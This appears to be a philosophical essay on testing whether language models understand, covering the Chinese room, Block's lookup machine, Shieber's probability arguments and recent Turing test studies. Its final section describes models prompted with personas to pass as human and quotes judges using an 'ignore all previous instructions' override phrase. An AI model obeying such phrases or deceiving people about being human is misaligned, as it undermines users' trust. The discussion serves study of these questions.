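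Both positions have awkward consequences. If examiners assume that a model can't understand, they have to treat a high score on a comprehension test as a sign that the test is bad, and they may have to give up tests they have long used on people. Examiners who think behaviour is enough have to accept the results of the tests they choose. Trott and his colleagues found that GPT-3 approached human scores on the false belief task, which asks, for example, where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. Anyone who thinks behaviour is enough then has to decide whether GPT-3 has beliefs about other people's beliefs, and whether one such task is enough to show this or several are needed.

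Trott points out that a person can set a strict requirement for understanding without joining the first camp. Someone might think that understanding a story requires an internal model of the situation it describes, and also that researchers could find out whether a language model has one. Evidence could then change this person's mind about a particular model.

Shieber (2007) explains in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* why each camp finds its own view obvious. Some people think intelligence is like a cold. Someone can cough and stay in bed without having one, because a cold also requires a germ. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If someone has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that they are faking their fluency. Understanding seems to lie between the two. A student can nod through a lecture she hasn't followed, but if she can answer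 any question about it and apply it to new cases, it is hard to say what she would be faking.

The two camps can also agree on a test result and draw opposite conclusions from it. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are stochastic parrots that don't think. If a model passes, someone who trusts the test will reject the third claim, while someone sure that the models are parrots will reject the first, and the result doesn't show which of them is right.

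### The luminous room

Searle's third premise was that form by itself is not enough for content. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argue that it already does about 90% of the work of his conclusion, and that he isn't entitled to assume it against researchers whose whole programme is a bet that it is false. To show that such a premise can seem obvious and still be false, they constructed a parallel argument about light:

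1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not luminance, and are not enough to produce it.

So electricity and magnetism are not light, and are not enough to produce it.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this creates electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room is pitch-black. The critic concludes that moving forces around could never produce light.

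The critic is wrong because the room does contain waves of the same general kind as light, but the man moves the magnet about a million billion times too slowly for anyone to see them. If Maxwell had said so, the critic could have answered that the speed was irrelevant, since the room already contained everything Maxwell's theory required. Searle likewise dismisses the slowness of the man in the Chinese room as irrelevant. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they object that he can't infer from how the room seems that no program could ever produce understanding, because nobody yet has a good theory of meaning.

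Searle replied that the two cases differ because physicists could investigate what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas 0s and 1s are abstract and have no physical effects to discover. If the Churchlands meant the program as an abstract pattern, he argued, it has no causal powers and the comparison with light fails. If they meant the physical machine that runs it, the comparison works but no longer supports strong AI, which holds that the physical details of the machine don't matter.

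This leaves out the possibility that a running program's organisation matters, whatever the machine is made of. A key's shape matters in this way. It is a physical fact with physical effects, yet a brass key and a steel key of the same shape open a lock equally well. So Searle's choice is not enough to defend the premise, though this reply doesn't show that any program has meaning.

The comparison with light has another weakness. Physicists could measure how fast light travels and how it bends, and check whether electromagnetic waves do the same. The Churchlands recommend similar research on the mind, but Searle and his opponents have no agreed measurement of understanding to start from.

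The Churchlands don't rely on the duck test either. They reject the Turing test as sufficient because they think it matters how a machine produces its answers, and they want research to establish which features of the brain are important. Some features, such as the way a brain smells when it rots, are presumably unnecessary for an artificial mind.

### When a procedure is a rival explanation

Philosophers argued in the 1970s about whether a machine's program gives a reason to deny that it thinks. James Moor (1976), in *An Analysis of the Turing Test*, treated passing the test as evidence of thinking, not as the definition of it. On his view, an observer can reasonably infer from a pass that a machine thinks, then change her mind if she learns more. *Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (Saygin and colleagues, 2000) recounts his two reasons for thinking the evidence good. A conversation can bear,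 directly or indirectly, on almost anything that people count as a sign of thinking, and the test is severe because a machine can't pass it with skill at only one task.

Moor's inductive view of the Turing test avoids circularity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes it from the behaviourist view, on which there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if one thinks. Moor needs only the weaker premise that things which pass a severe test usually think. He defended the inductive view again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001).

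Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that evidence supports an explanation only if it is the best one, and that Moor hadn't shown that his was. As Saygin and colleagues tell it, Stalker proposed to explain a computer's success by its physical structure, its program and its surroundings, without mentioning thought. He accepted that thinking may be the best explanation of what people do, but argued that computers differ enough from people to need another.

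Moor answered that two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. It can be explained in terms of physics, circuits or the program, and these explanations don't compete. An explanation that mentions thinking could be another of this kind, and easier to follow than one that lists thousands of instructions. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) he argued similarly that a computer may be making decisions even if it chooses its moves by calculating a polynomial.

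Rapaport applies the same reasoning to people. A human brain just fires neurons, in the same sense that a critic may say a language model just stitches words together, yet almost everyone agrees that the brain's firing produces meaning. Neurons fire in someone who understands a joke and in someone who doesn't, so the fact that they fire can't explain the difference.

Moor seems right about explanations as general as "it follows a program". But some descriptions of a procedure do compete with understanding, because they predict different behaviour. "It looks up stored measurements" predicts that LOOK-UP will fail on any time missing from its table. Trott gives a real example. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on a dataset meant to test whether it could draw inferences. But the questions contained words that gave away the answers, and when researchers removed these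 clues, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. This result supported the explanation that BERT relied on those words over the explanation that it could draw the inferences.

Stalker was also right that anyone who claims that a machine thinks has to compare that explanation with others, not just offer it as another possibility. Moor's point that explanations in terms of thinking are easier to follow is a weak reason to believe them, since an easy explanation can be false. People used similar language about ELIZA, a 1960s program that produced stock phrases such as "And how does that make you feel?"

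### Six conditions for a fair test

These arguments suggest six conditions for a test that neither camp can dismiss as rigged. No single author lists all of them.

1. **The test names its target.** The designer specifies the system and the target, as Chen and colleagues ask. Otherwise a pass on one thing will count as a pass on something larger. A model that works out whom "they" refers to in a sentence has shown some skill with pronouns, and whether this says anything about its grasp of politics or physics needs a further argument.

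2. **The definition of a pass doesn't mention the disputed mechanism or material.** It can't require neurons or forbid word prediction, because that would decide the question before anyone took the test. The philosopher Ned Block, as Saygin and colleagues describe, considered an example in which people have worked and talked with Martians for years, and then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently. Refusing to call the Martians intelligent on that ground alone would be chauvinism. Block still thinks that inner processing matters, and the condition leaves room for this. A test may ask whether a system uses a general rule or a list of stored answers, since either a brain or a chip could do either.

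3. **Either result is possible.** Trott complains that Searle never says what mechanism would justify saying that a system understands. Bender and Koller do better, since they describe training data that would go some way towards meeting their requirement. Supporters of the models have the same duty to say which failures would make them withdraw their claim.

4. **The designer names a rival explanation that predicts something different.** The rival might be memorised answers, telltale words or luck. Without one, nobody can say what a pass counts against. Researchers discovered what BERT was doing only because they had a particular shortcut in mind and could remove it.

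5. **People take the test under the same conditions.** In a BBC interview in 1952, Turing described a jury that puts questions to a hidden machine, and added that the jury should sometimes face a real person. Shieber quotes his reason, which was to stop jurors from saying "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. Human scores also expose bad questions. If most competent people fail an item, a model's failure on it is a poor reason to deny that the model understands.

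6. **The designer sets the pass mark beforehand.** Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, suggests that serious people in 1960 would have said a current model could think if he had brought one back to show them. Even Searle conceded that AI researchers were right to complain when critics moved the goalposts after each success, though he believed that no simulation was even playing the game. Supporters can cheat too, by running twenty tests and announcing the best result. Choosing between average and expert human performance as the standard may be a little arbitrary, but it is less so before anyone has seen the scores.

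A test that meets all six conditions can still be bad, because the target may be trivial or the rival implausible. The conditions make it possible for someone who expected the other result to learn something.

### How far a result should change someone's mind

Probability theory offers a way to say how much someone should learn. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the system understands, divided by the probability of the same result if the named rival is true. By Bayes' rule, a standard theorem about evidence,

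odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

where the odds compare understanding with the rival. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a model that understands contracts and a model that has only memorised old exam papers would each have a 90% chance of passing an exam on contracts. The ratio of these chances is 90/90, or 1, and multiplying the odds of understanding against memorisation by 1 leaves them unchanged. Passing the exam therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

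Now suppose that an examiner writes a follow-up probe, a question chosen to check a related case, which the first model would pass 80% of the time and the second only 20%. A pass has a ratio of 4. If the examiner uses three independent probes and the model passes them all, the combined ratio is

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Someone who began with odds of 1 to 10 in favour of understanding should end with odds of 6.4 to 1 in favour. If these are the only two explanations, the probability they assign to understanding should rise from about 9% to about 86%.

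The three probes are independent only if, on either explanation, passing one doesn't make passing the next any more likely. If they are the same puzzle with different names, a model that has memorised one solution may pass them all. The combined ratio could then be little more than 4, and the probability of understanding would rise only to about 29%.

The formula also limits how selectively people can use evidence. If a pass is more likely with understanding than without it, a failure must be less likely with understanding. For each of the probes above, a failure has a ratio of 20/80, or one quarter. A critic who counts failures on these probes against a model therefore has to count passes in its favour, and a supporter who counts the passes has to count the failures too.

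A pass and a failure need not shift the odds by equal amounts, though. On an easy question, a model that understands might succeed 99% of the time and the rival 90%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model understands by only 1.1, while a failure divides them by ten, so a critic can fairly give more weight to a silly mistake than to a right answer. On a hard question, the figures might be 30% and 1%. A pass then multiplies the odds by 30, while a failure lowers them by less than a third.

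If a critic gives understanding no chance, no test result can change their mind, because the odds start at 0 and 0 × 64 is still 0. This is one way to beg the question. Duck testers who define understanding as giving the right answers make the opposite mistake. On their definition, a system without understanding has no chance of passing, so the bottom of the ratio is zero and one pass settles the question. Starting from zero is sometimes reasonable, as with the claim that some bachelors are married, which is false by definition. But a critic who puts understanding in that category needs an argument that the other side could accept, and the test can't provide one.

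The formula also clarifies the dispute between Moor and Stalker. The claim "It only predicts words" can't be used to fill in the bottom of the ratio until someone says how often a word predictor without understanding would pass. With that figure, the claim becomes a rival explanation that a test can check. A result that gives a ratio of 64 against memorised answers may still give a ratio of 1 against a rival nobody has thought of, which is a reason to invite critics to propose rivals.

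### Fair comparisons with people

A test can demand too many traits that are peculiar to people. Turing listed things that critics said machines would never do, including enjoying strawberries and cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* asks why an intelligent creature from elsewhere in the universe would have to enjoy them. The imitation game has this fault throughout, since a machine passes only by seeming human. Saygin and colleagues report an example from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who noted that English speakers can say how they would pronounce the plurals of invented words such as "platch" and "snorp", using knowledge they can't put into words. The question could expose a machine that understood a great deal but had never heard English. Michie also noticed that a machine might fail the test by explaining its own expertise better than human experts can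 explain theirs.

A failure may also come from the way an examiner presents a question. A language model receives text as tokens, not separate letters, so miscounting the letters in "unhappiness" is poor evidence that it doesn't know what unhappiness is. In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Jared Moore (2022) is not persuaded by complaints that examiners don't put questions in a form that suits models, because he is asking whether models understand human language, not whether they have some other kind of understanding. His answer is reasonable for a test of everyday language, since people won't rewrite their questions to suit a machine. It doesn't help an examiner testing whether a model understands gravity, because the model might fail on the wording rather than the physics.

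Comparisons can also favour machines. Programs have won the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the Turing test, with what Moore calls smoke and mirrors. They succeeded partly because people readily see minds in things that talk. A model may also have been trained on thousands of similar questions, while the people in the comparison see the format for the first time.

Critics sometimes compare models with an imaginary person who never contradicts himself or misses an obvious point, though real people do both. If examiners don't collect human answers, they may treat a mistake as proof that a model lacks understanding when a tired graduate would have made it too. Moore recommends what the psychologist Chaz Firestone calls species-fair comparisons, which means giving people and models the same instructions, examples, time and tools where possible, and reporting any differences.

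Even under equal conditions, the same score can be stronger evidence of understanding for a person than for a model, because other explanations for the score may be less likely for the person. Few law students could memorise every past bar exam paper, so a pass is strong evidence that a student didn't rely on memorisation, but it may be weak evidence for a model like GPT-4, which was trained on much of the internet. Human scores help to show whether the questions are good, but not how likely it is that a model reached its answers without understanding.

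### Objections to a neutral test

A follower of Searle could object that testing performance changes the subject, because people wanted to know whether machines understand. Turing did propose replacing "Can machines think?" with a question about his game. Moor saw that if the old question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the new one is a good replacement. Shieber adds that someone could equally propose replacing the old question with a test of calculating square roots, and that proposal would be open to the same objection.

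The complaint succeeds against a test with no stated connection to understanding, but it is much weaker against a test for what people ordinarily count as understanding. Teachers decide whether a pupil understands fractions by asking her to explain them, use them on a new problem and find the error in a wrong answer, and none of these criteria refers to brains. A critic may reply that these signs are reliable only in creatures like us. That could be true, but the disagreement is then about how much more likely the signs are with understanding than without it, and no longer about what is being tested.

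Some critics will insist that understanding is biological by definition. They can use the word that way, and no neutral test measures understanding in that sense. But then "models don't understand" means only that models aren't biological, and we can't infer from it what the models will do. Masley observes that people who deny that AI can really think usually infer a good deal from that, for example that AI will never discover anything new. Such inferences require a sense of "think" in which thinking affects what a system can do, and a test can provide evidence about thinking in that sense.

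The demand for experience is harder to answer. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew it had written it. Turing thought this standard, applied strictly, would leave each of us sure only of our own mind. His answer was an early form of the other minds reply, which holds that we should judge machines by the same standard as people.

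This reply is a little hasty. We each know that other people have the same kind of brain and childhood as we do, which gives us a reason to credit them with experience. An examiner can't get an equally strong reason to credit a machine with experience by talking to it, however many questions they ask.

Whether understanding requires experience is a separate question. Masley distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to be someone, from access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. He argues that understanding mostly depends on neither, and that where it does depend on consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, which a machine could have. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, takes a similar approach to explanations. He asks whether the cause a model gives correctly predicts what happens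 when someone acts on it, and leaves open whether the model feels anything. Both choose what to test without proving that experience is irrelevant. That choice seems sensible for fractions and contracts, where teachers can mark a pupil's work without checking her feelings, but it is less sensible for grief or the taste of strawberries.

A last objection comes from a tradition associated with the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who hold that making a claim means taking on a commitment. The speaker must give reasons for the claim if asked, and if it conflicts with her other claims, she must give something up. Chacón Sartori reports an argument by Sambrotta that language models follow statistical patterns rather than these rules, so they can appear to reason without standing in what Sellars called the space of reasons.

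The contrast between patterns and rules repeats the problem that Moor found in Stalker's reply. A chess player's neurons follow electrochemical patterns, but she still obeys the rules of chess. To show that a model isn't following rules, a critic needs behaviour that the patterns predict but the rules forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simply declaring that machines are the wrong sort of thing to follow such rules would beg the question.

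Part of being answerable is a skill that examiners can test. They can ask a model for its reasons, show it that two of its claims conflict, and see whether it withdraws one of them along with everything that depended on it. The other part is accountability, which Fenoglio finds missing in models. But if a parliament made models liable for what they say, their understanding of contracts would not improve.

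## Follow-up questions and the possibility of memorised answers

In 1950 Turing answered Jefferson's demand for a heartfelt sonnet by imagining an oral examination. A machine has written a sonnet that opens "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the machine of Christmas. The machine agrees that he does, in a way. The examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick surely wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

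Turing noted that examiners already use this method on people to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A student can memorise a poem along with a page of notes on its metre, and the notes will let her answer the question about spring. They probably won't help with the question about Mr Pickwick, which the examiner asks only because of her answer about winter. A good reply to that question is much more likely if she understands the line than if she is reciting, so it has a high likelihood ratio.

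The examination is a simplified version of the Turing test, or imitation game. In the full game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and decides which is which. Turing first described a version in which a man pretends to be a woman, then asked whether judges would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that this was a forecast, although the organisers of a 2014 contest treated it as a pass mark.

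### A machine with a reply for everything

Follow-up questions work as a test of understanding because nobody can prepare answers to all of them. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy considered a hypothetical machine that stored a reply to every input it could receive. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block turned this idea into a full argument. He imagines programmers who store one sensible reply to every remark a judge could open a conversation with. They do the same for every remark the judge could make next, and so on until they have covered every possible conversation of up to an hour. They model the replies on what a woman called Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It can answer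 the question about Mr Pickwick because the programmers have already stored a reply to it.

Block used the machine to defend what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He first made the opposing view as strong as he could. A definition of intelligence that relies on judges is weak because judges can be gullible. ELIZA, which he describes as two hundred lines of code, mostly looked for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

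So Block left the judges out. He allowed his opponents a definition of a "sensible" reply that doesn't beg the question, although he doubted anyone could supply one. He also let them require a capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might have said, not just to what she did say. The machine has this capacity for an hour at a time, but Block argues it still has no intelligence. Shieber compares it to a teleprinter, which passes on someone else's clever remarks without being clever.

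Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. Its behaviour differs from Aunt Bertha's in at least one way, since she can keep talking after an hour and it can't. Block could add another hour of replies, but any finite store eventually runs out. However, a judge with only an hour would never see the machine run out.

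### From a sample to a capacity

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing a Turing test can't strictly prove intelligence. He argues that passing can come so close to proof that the difference has no practical importance. For this argument to work, he has to show that a system that passes could also have answered questions nobody asked, and that it isn't looking up its answers in a table.

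He begins with a dartboard painted black except for one red region of unknown size. Someone throws darts at random, and three-quarters of them land in the red. If she threw only four darts, she learns little about the region's size, because even on a board that is exactly half red, three or more out of four will land in the red about 31% of the time. If she threw a hundred and 75 landed in the red, she can be fairly sure that more than half of the board is red, even though the darts touched only a hundred points.

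The board represents all the lines of questioning a judge could pursue, and the red region represents those the system would answer sensibly. Shieber says that a system has a general capacity if the red region covers more than half of the board. Even people don't answer sensibly 100% of the time. The examiner picks *k* lines of questioning at random and passes the system if at least 75% of its replies are sensible.

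A system with exactly half of the board red should fail on *k*/2 of the questions on average. To pass, it must fail on no more than *k*/4, which is half as many as expected. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of such luck. If the expected number of failures is μ, the chance that the actual number falls short of it by a fraction δ or more is at most exp(−μδ²/2). Here μ is *k*/2 and δ is ½, so

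chance of passing by luck ≤ exp(−(*k*/2) × (½)² / 2) = exp(−*k*/16)

For 100 questions this comes to about 1 in 520, for 300 to about 1 in 140 million, and for 1,000 to about 1 in 10²⁷. Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 questions, which doesn't match his formula, and infers that if examiners tested as many incapable systems as there are people on Earth, none would pass. With the corrected figure, up to about 58 out of eight billion might pass. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the bound is well above the exact chance of passing. With half of the board red, the exact chance of getting at least 75 out of 100 is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the exact chance for 300 questions is even smaller than the figure he printed.

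The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes questions are chosen at random, and judges don't choose them that way. Shieber notes that this can help judges, since one who builds each question on the last answer, as Turing's examiner did, may find a weakness much faster than random questioning would. But if every judge asks how the other player's day is going, the test covers only a small part of possible conversation, and a thousand more such questions will only make the measurement of that part more precise.

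### A table larger than the universe

Shieber's second step is to rule out a table of memorised answers. Such a table needs a separate entry for every line of questioning it covers, and the number of entries grows very quickly as conversations get longer. Shannon estimated that each character of English carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), because readers can usually guess the next letter from the ones before it. That is roughly five bits per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 2⁵, or 32.

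To find where this becomes impossible, Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold. Physics suggests that nobody could store a bit in a space narrower than about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which allows at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Then

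log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 bits ≈ 670 characters ≈ 140 words

A table of memorised answers the size of the universe would run out of entries after about 140 words of open conversation, which takes less than a minute to say aloud. If the universe could store a thousand orders of magnitude more than this estimate assumes, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Later work in physics suggests a smaller capacity of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would reduce the limit to about 80 words.

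The argument that a table of memorised answers would be too large to store works only if the examiner chooses her questions at random. A table covering only the thousand questions she asks would fit on a memory stick, and she can rule it out only if whoever built it couldn't predict those questions. In that case, good answers to the sample imply good answers to at least half of the questions she might have asked, and a table of that many answers would still be impossibly large.

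Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and he leaves open whether some other argument succeeds. His reply won't persuade someone who agrees with Searle, because the man in Searle's Chinese room follows a rulebook, which need not be a lookup table.

The storage argument is easy to apply to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, and log₂ of that is about 43. By Shieber's reckoning, a table of this size could cover only about nine words. So no language model can be anything like Block's machine, although models do memorise some passages word for word.

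The remaining rival explanation is that the model uses a collection of shortcuts. ELIZA had no table of answers, but its rules produced some reply to every sentence anyone could type. A language model might contain millions of much better rules, each suited to a familiar type of question, along with memorised passages. Such a collection would take up little space, so the size of the universe doesn't rule it out. A supporter of the models may fairly ask how a collection that could cope with any new question would differ from understanding. To answer, a critic has to name questions on which the shortcuts would fail. Researchers exposed one such shortcut, BERT's reliance on telltale words, by removing those words.

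### Sums without end

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tables without using physics. Choi asks what the rulebook in Searle's room must contain. People outside can write, in Chinese, "What is four times thirty-seven?", or ask for the sum of any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, so a table of all the answers would need infinitely many pages. Any finite rulebook that handles every such question must therefore contain a method for doing arithmetic, as EQUATION contains a method for computing falls.

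This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't by itself rule out Block's machine. A judge can type only a limited number of digits in an hour, so she can set only a limited number of sums, and Block's programmers could in principle have stored them all. To rule out that table, Choi also has to appeal to its size. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ different strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. That count includes gibberish, but even at Shieber's figure of five bits per word, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, still far more than the number of atoms.

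Arithmetic is convenient for ruling out memorised answers because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. If a model with no calculator correctly multiplies most of the pairs an examiner picks at random, it cannot simply have memorised the answers. But this shows only that the model contains a reliable method for multiplying, as a pocket calculator does, and few people think a calculator understands numbers.

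Choi extends the argument to geography, history and the rest of conversation, arguing that the questions about these are endless too. The argument is weaker here than for arithmetic. A native speaker of Chinese would be expected to add 17 and 26, but she can answer "I've no idea" to most questions about the rivers of Mongolia, and a rulebook could do the same without any general method.

Choi also proposes that a system memorises if its description has to grow as it gives more answers, and knows if its description stays the same size while the number of answers grows without limit. This definition correctly classes Block's machine as memorising. Oddly, it also implies that an adding circuit does not know addition, because the circuit needs more parts to handle longer numbers. A short program that adds numbers of any length does know addition, even if it and the circuit agree on every sum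 that anyone ever gives them. Follow-up questions short enough for both to handle could not tell them apart, so an examiner would have to look inside.

Choi concludes that Searle's third premise is false wherever there are definite right answers, because meaning in such a domain just is an arrangement of functions that produces those answers. Searle would reject that account of meaning, so the argument begs the question against him. The point about the rulebook doesn't rely on that account, but it does little to challenge Searle, since he had already allowed the man any program.

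### Why a transcript convinces only the person who asked

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where it means convincing someone of a fact by answering their randomly chosen questions. Suppose Peter shows Victoria two large networks of dots joined by lines and claims that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Checking this herself could take Victoria longer than she will live. Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one it came from. He can work this out if the networks differ, but if they are the same network drawn in two ways, he can only guess and will be right half the time. In that case, his chance of answering correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

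Victoria now has good reason to believe Peter, but she can't give other people the same reason by publishing a record of what happened. The record would contain her ten choices and his ten matching answers, and she could have written it without him. Readers don't know whether she tossed a coin, or whether she told Peter the results beforehand.

Published conversations with a machine have the same defect. The judge may have kept to a subject she knew the program handled well, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo", or had fifty conversations and published only the best one. A reviewer of his paper objected that scientific papers are no different, since their readers haven't run the experiments. Shieber agreed, and answered that people trust papers because false results tend not to replicate and frauds occasionally come to light. Anyone who doubts a transcript from a public chatbot can likewise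 ask it something else.

The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Victoria's method works only if Peter doesn't know the coin tosses in advance, and a model that has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers is like a Peter who does. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the internet, where benchmarks are published. Turing's examination about the sonnet is also online, and people have been reprinting it since 1950. A chatbot that explains why Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to a winter's day may be repeating a memorised answer, which the question was supposed to rule out.

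Examiners can keep their questions secret, but then the public has to trust the examiners. The questions also become less secret with use, because a company that runs a model on its own computers receives every question sent to it. Writing new questions each time avoids both problems, but it takes more work and makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) see value in Turing's game partly because a judge can notice a weak answer and press on it, whereas most benchmarks are fixed lists of narrow questions.

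### Whether a language model is a relay

Even when an honest judge asks unpredictable questions, the answers can come from someone other than the party being tested. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, using a trick he learned from a comic book. He lets the first grandmaster open, makes the same move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. Both grandmasters face brilliant play because they are really playing each other.

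Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is then talking with an intelligent human being and might reasonably pass the program, so the two tests may provide no evidence about the program itself. Laboratories can prevent this by cutting a machine off from everyone except the judge.

A critic might say that language models are relays too, and that judges impressed by one are really impressed by the people who wrote its training text. This is partly true. Aunt Bertha's machine is a relay with a long delay, and so is a language model when it repeats a memorised passage. A chatbot with a search engine may reword a web page that answers the question, so an examiner interested in the model itself should switch off search.

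The relay explanation seems wrong as a general account of language models, though, because a relay needs someone else to have dealt with the question. The grandmasters reply to the position on the board, and Aunt Bertha's reply to every remark is already stored. When a model is asked to multiply two random twenty-digit numbers, or to seat eight dinner guests whose quarrels the examiner has just made up, almost certainly nobody else has dealt with the question. The relay explanation predicts that the model will fail at such tasks, so success is evidence against it.

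The critic can still argue that people supplied the methods, if not the answers. Choi says something like this about the Chinese room. Somebody had to understand Chinese to write the rulebook, but the finished book can be used to answer questions its author never thought of. A student who learns long division from a textbook can likewise solve problems its author never thought of, and nobody says she is just relaying the author's answers. Anyone who thinks understanding requires the right causal history may still distinguish the model from the student, but not on the grounds that the model is just relaying messages.

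### What recent Turing tests have found

People have run the imitation game with language models several times. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first clear passes in the three-player version. In its studies, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and as the human player. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen's 2026 paper added a fifteen-minute test with online participants only, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

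Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, with background information about the game. Others received a "persona" as well, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers counted how often judges chose the machine as the human:

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
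| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A machine passes if judges can't pick out the human more often than chance. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human almost three times out of four. ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention, and they usually identified it as the machine.

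Temtsin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran games without a time limit in a New Zealand laboratory, and judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. When a man pretended to be a woman, as in Turing's original game, judges were right in only 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that earlier models may have passed because the games were too short.

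This explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well. In their own data, judges who took longer were not significantly more accurate, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed when the game lasted fifteen minutes. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its instructions to answer in formal language in no more than two sentences may have given it away.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), a study from Finland, supports this reading. The researchers expected Finnish to be hard for a model because there is less of it in the training text and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They too set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were undecided. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on language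 in this way they were wrong more often than right. With so few games, the result is not very precise. If judges who made a choice were really right 60% of the time, they would still do this badly in roughly one study out of five.

Shieber's argument depends on the number and variety of questions, which a test's length in minutes measures poorly. In Jones and Bergen's short games, a typical conversation had eight messages, or about four questions and four answers. The fifteen-minute games allowed about eleven questions. The Finnish judges took up to an hour and a half but averaged only about five questions each. Hundreds of games together cover many more questions, but the questions were often of the same sort. Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's short games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

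More skilled judges might identify models more reliably. The most accurate judges in the short games typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though their accuracy may have come from skill rather than these tactics. Rapaport expects experts to see failings in language models that ordinary users miss. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much judges said they knew about the models, but they didn't recruit experts, offer prizes for being right or let people practise with feedback. No one has shown that a model would still pass after several hours of determined questioning.

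Even a perfect test of this kind would measure something other than understanding. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and his results support this. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model's weights, and it is hard to believe that an instruction to use slang doubled its understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although only GPT-4o could have discussed the sonnet. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

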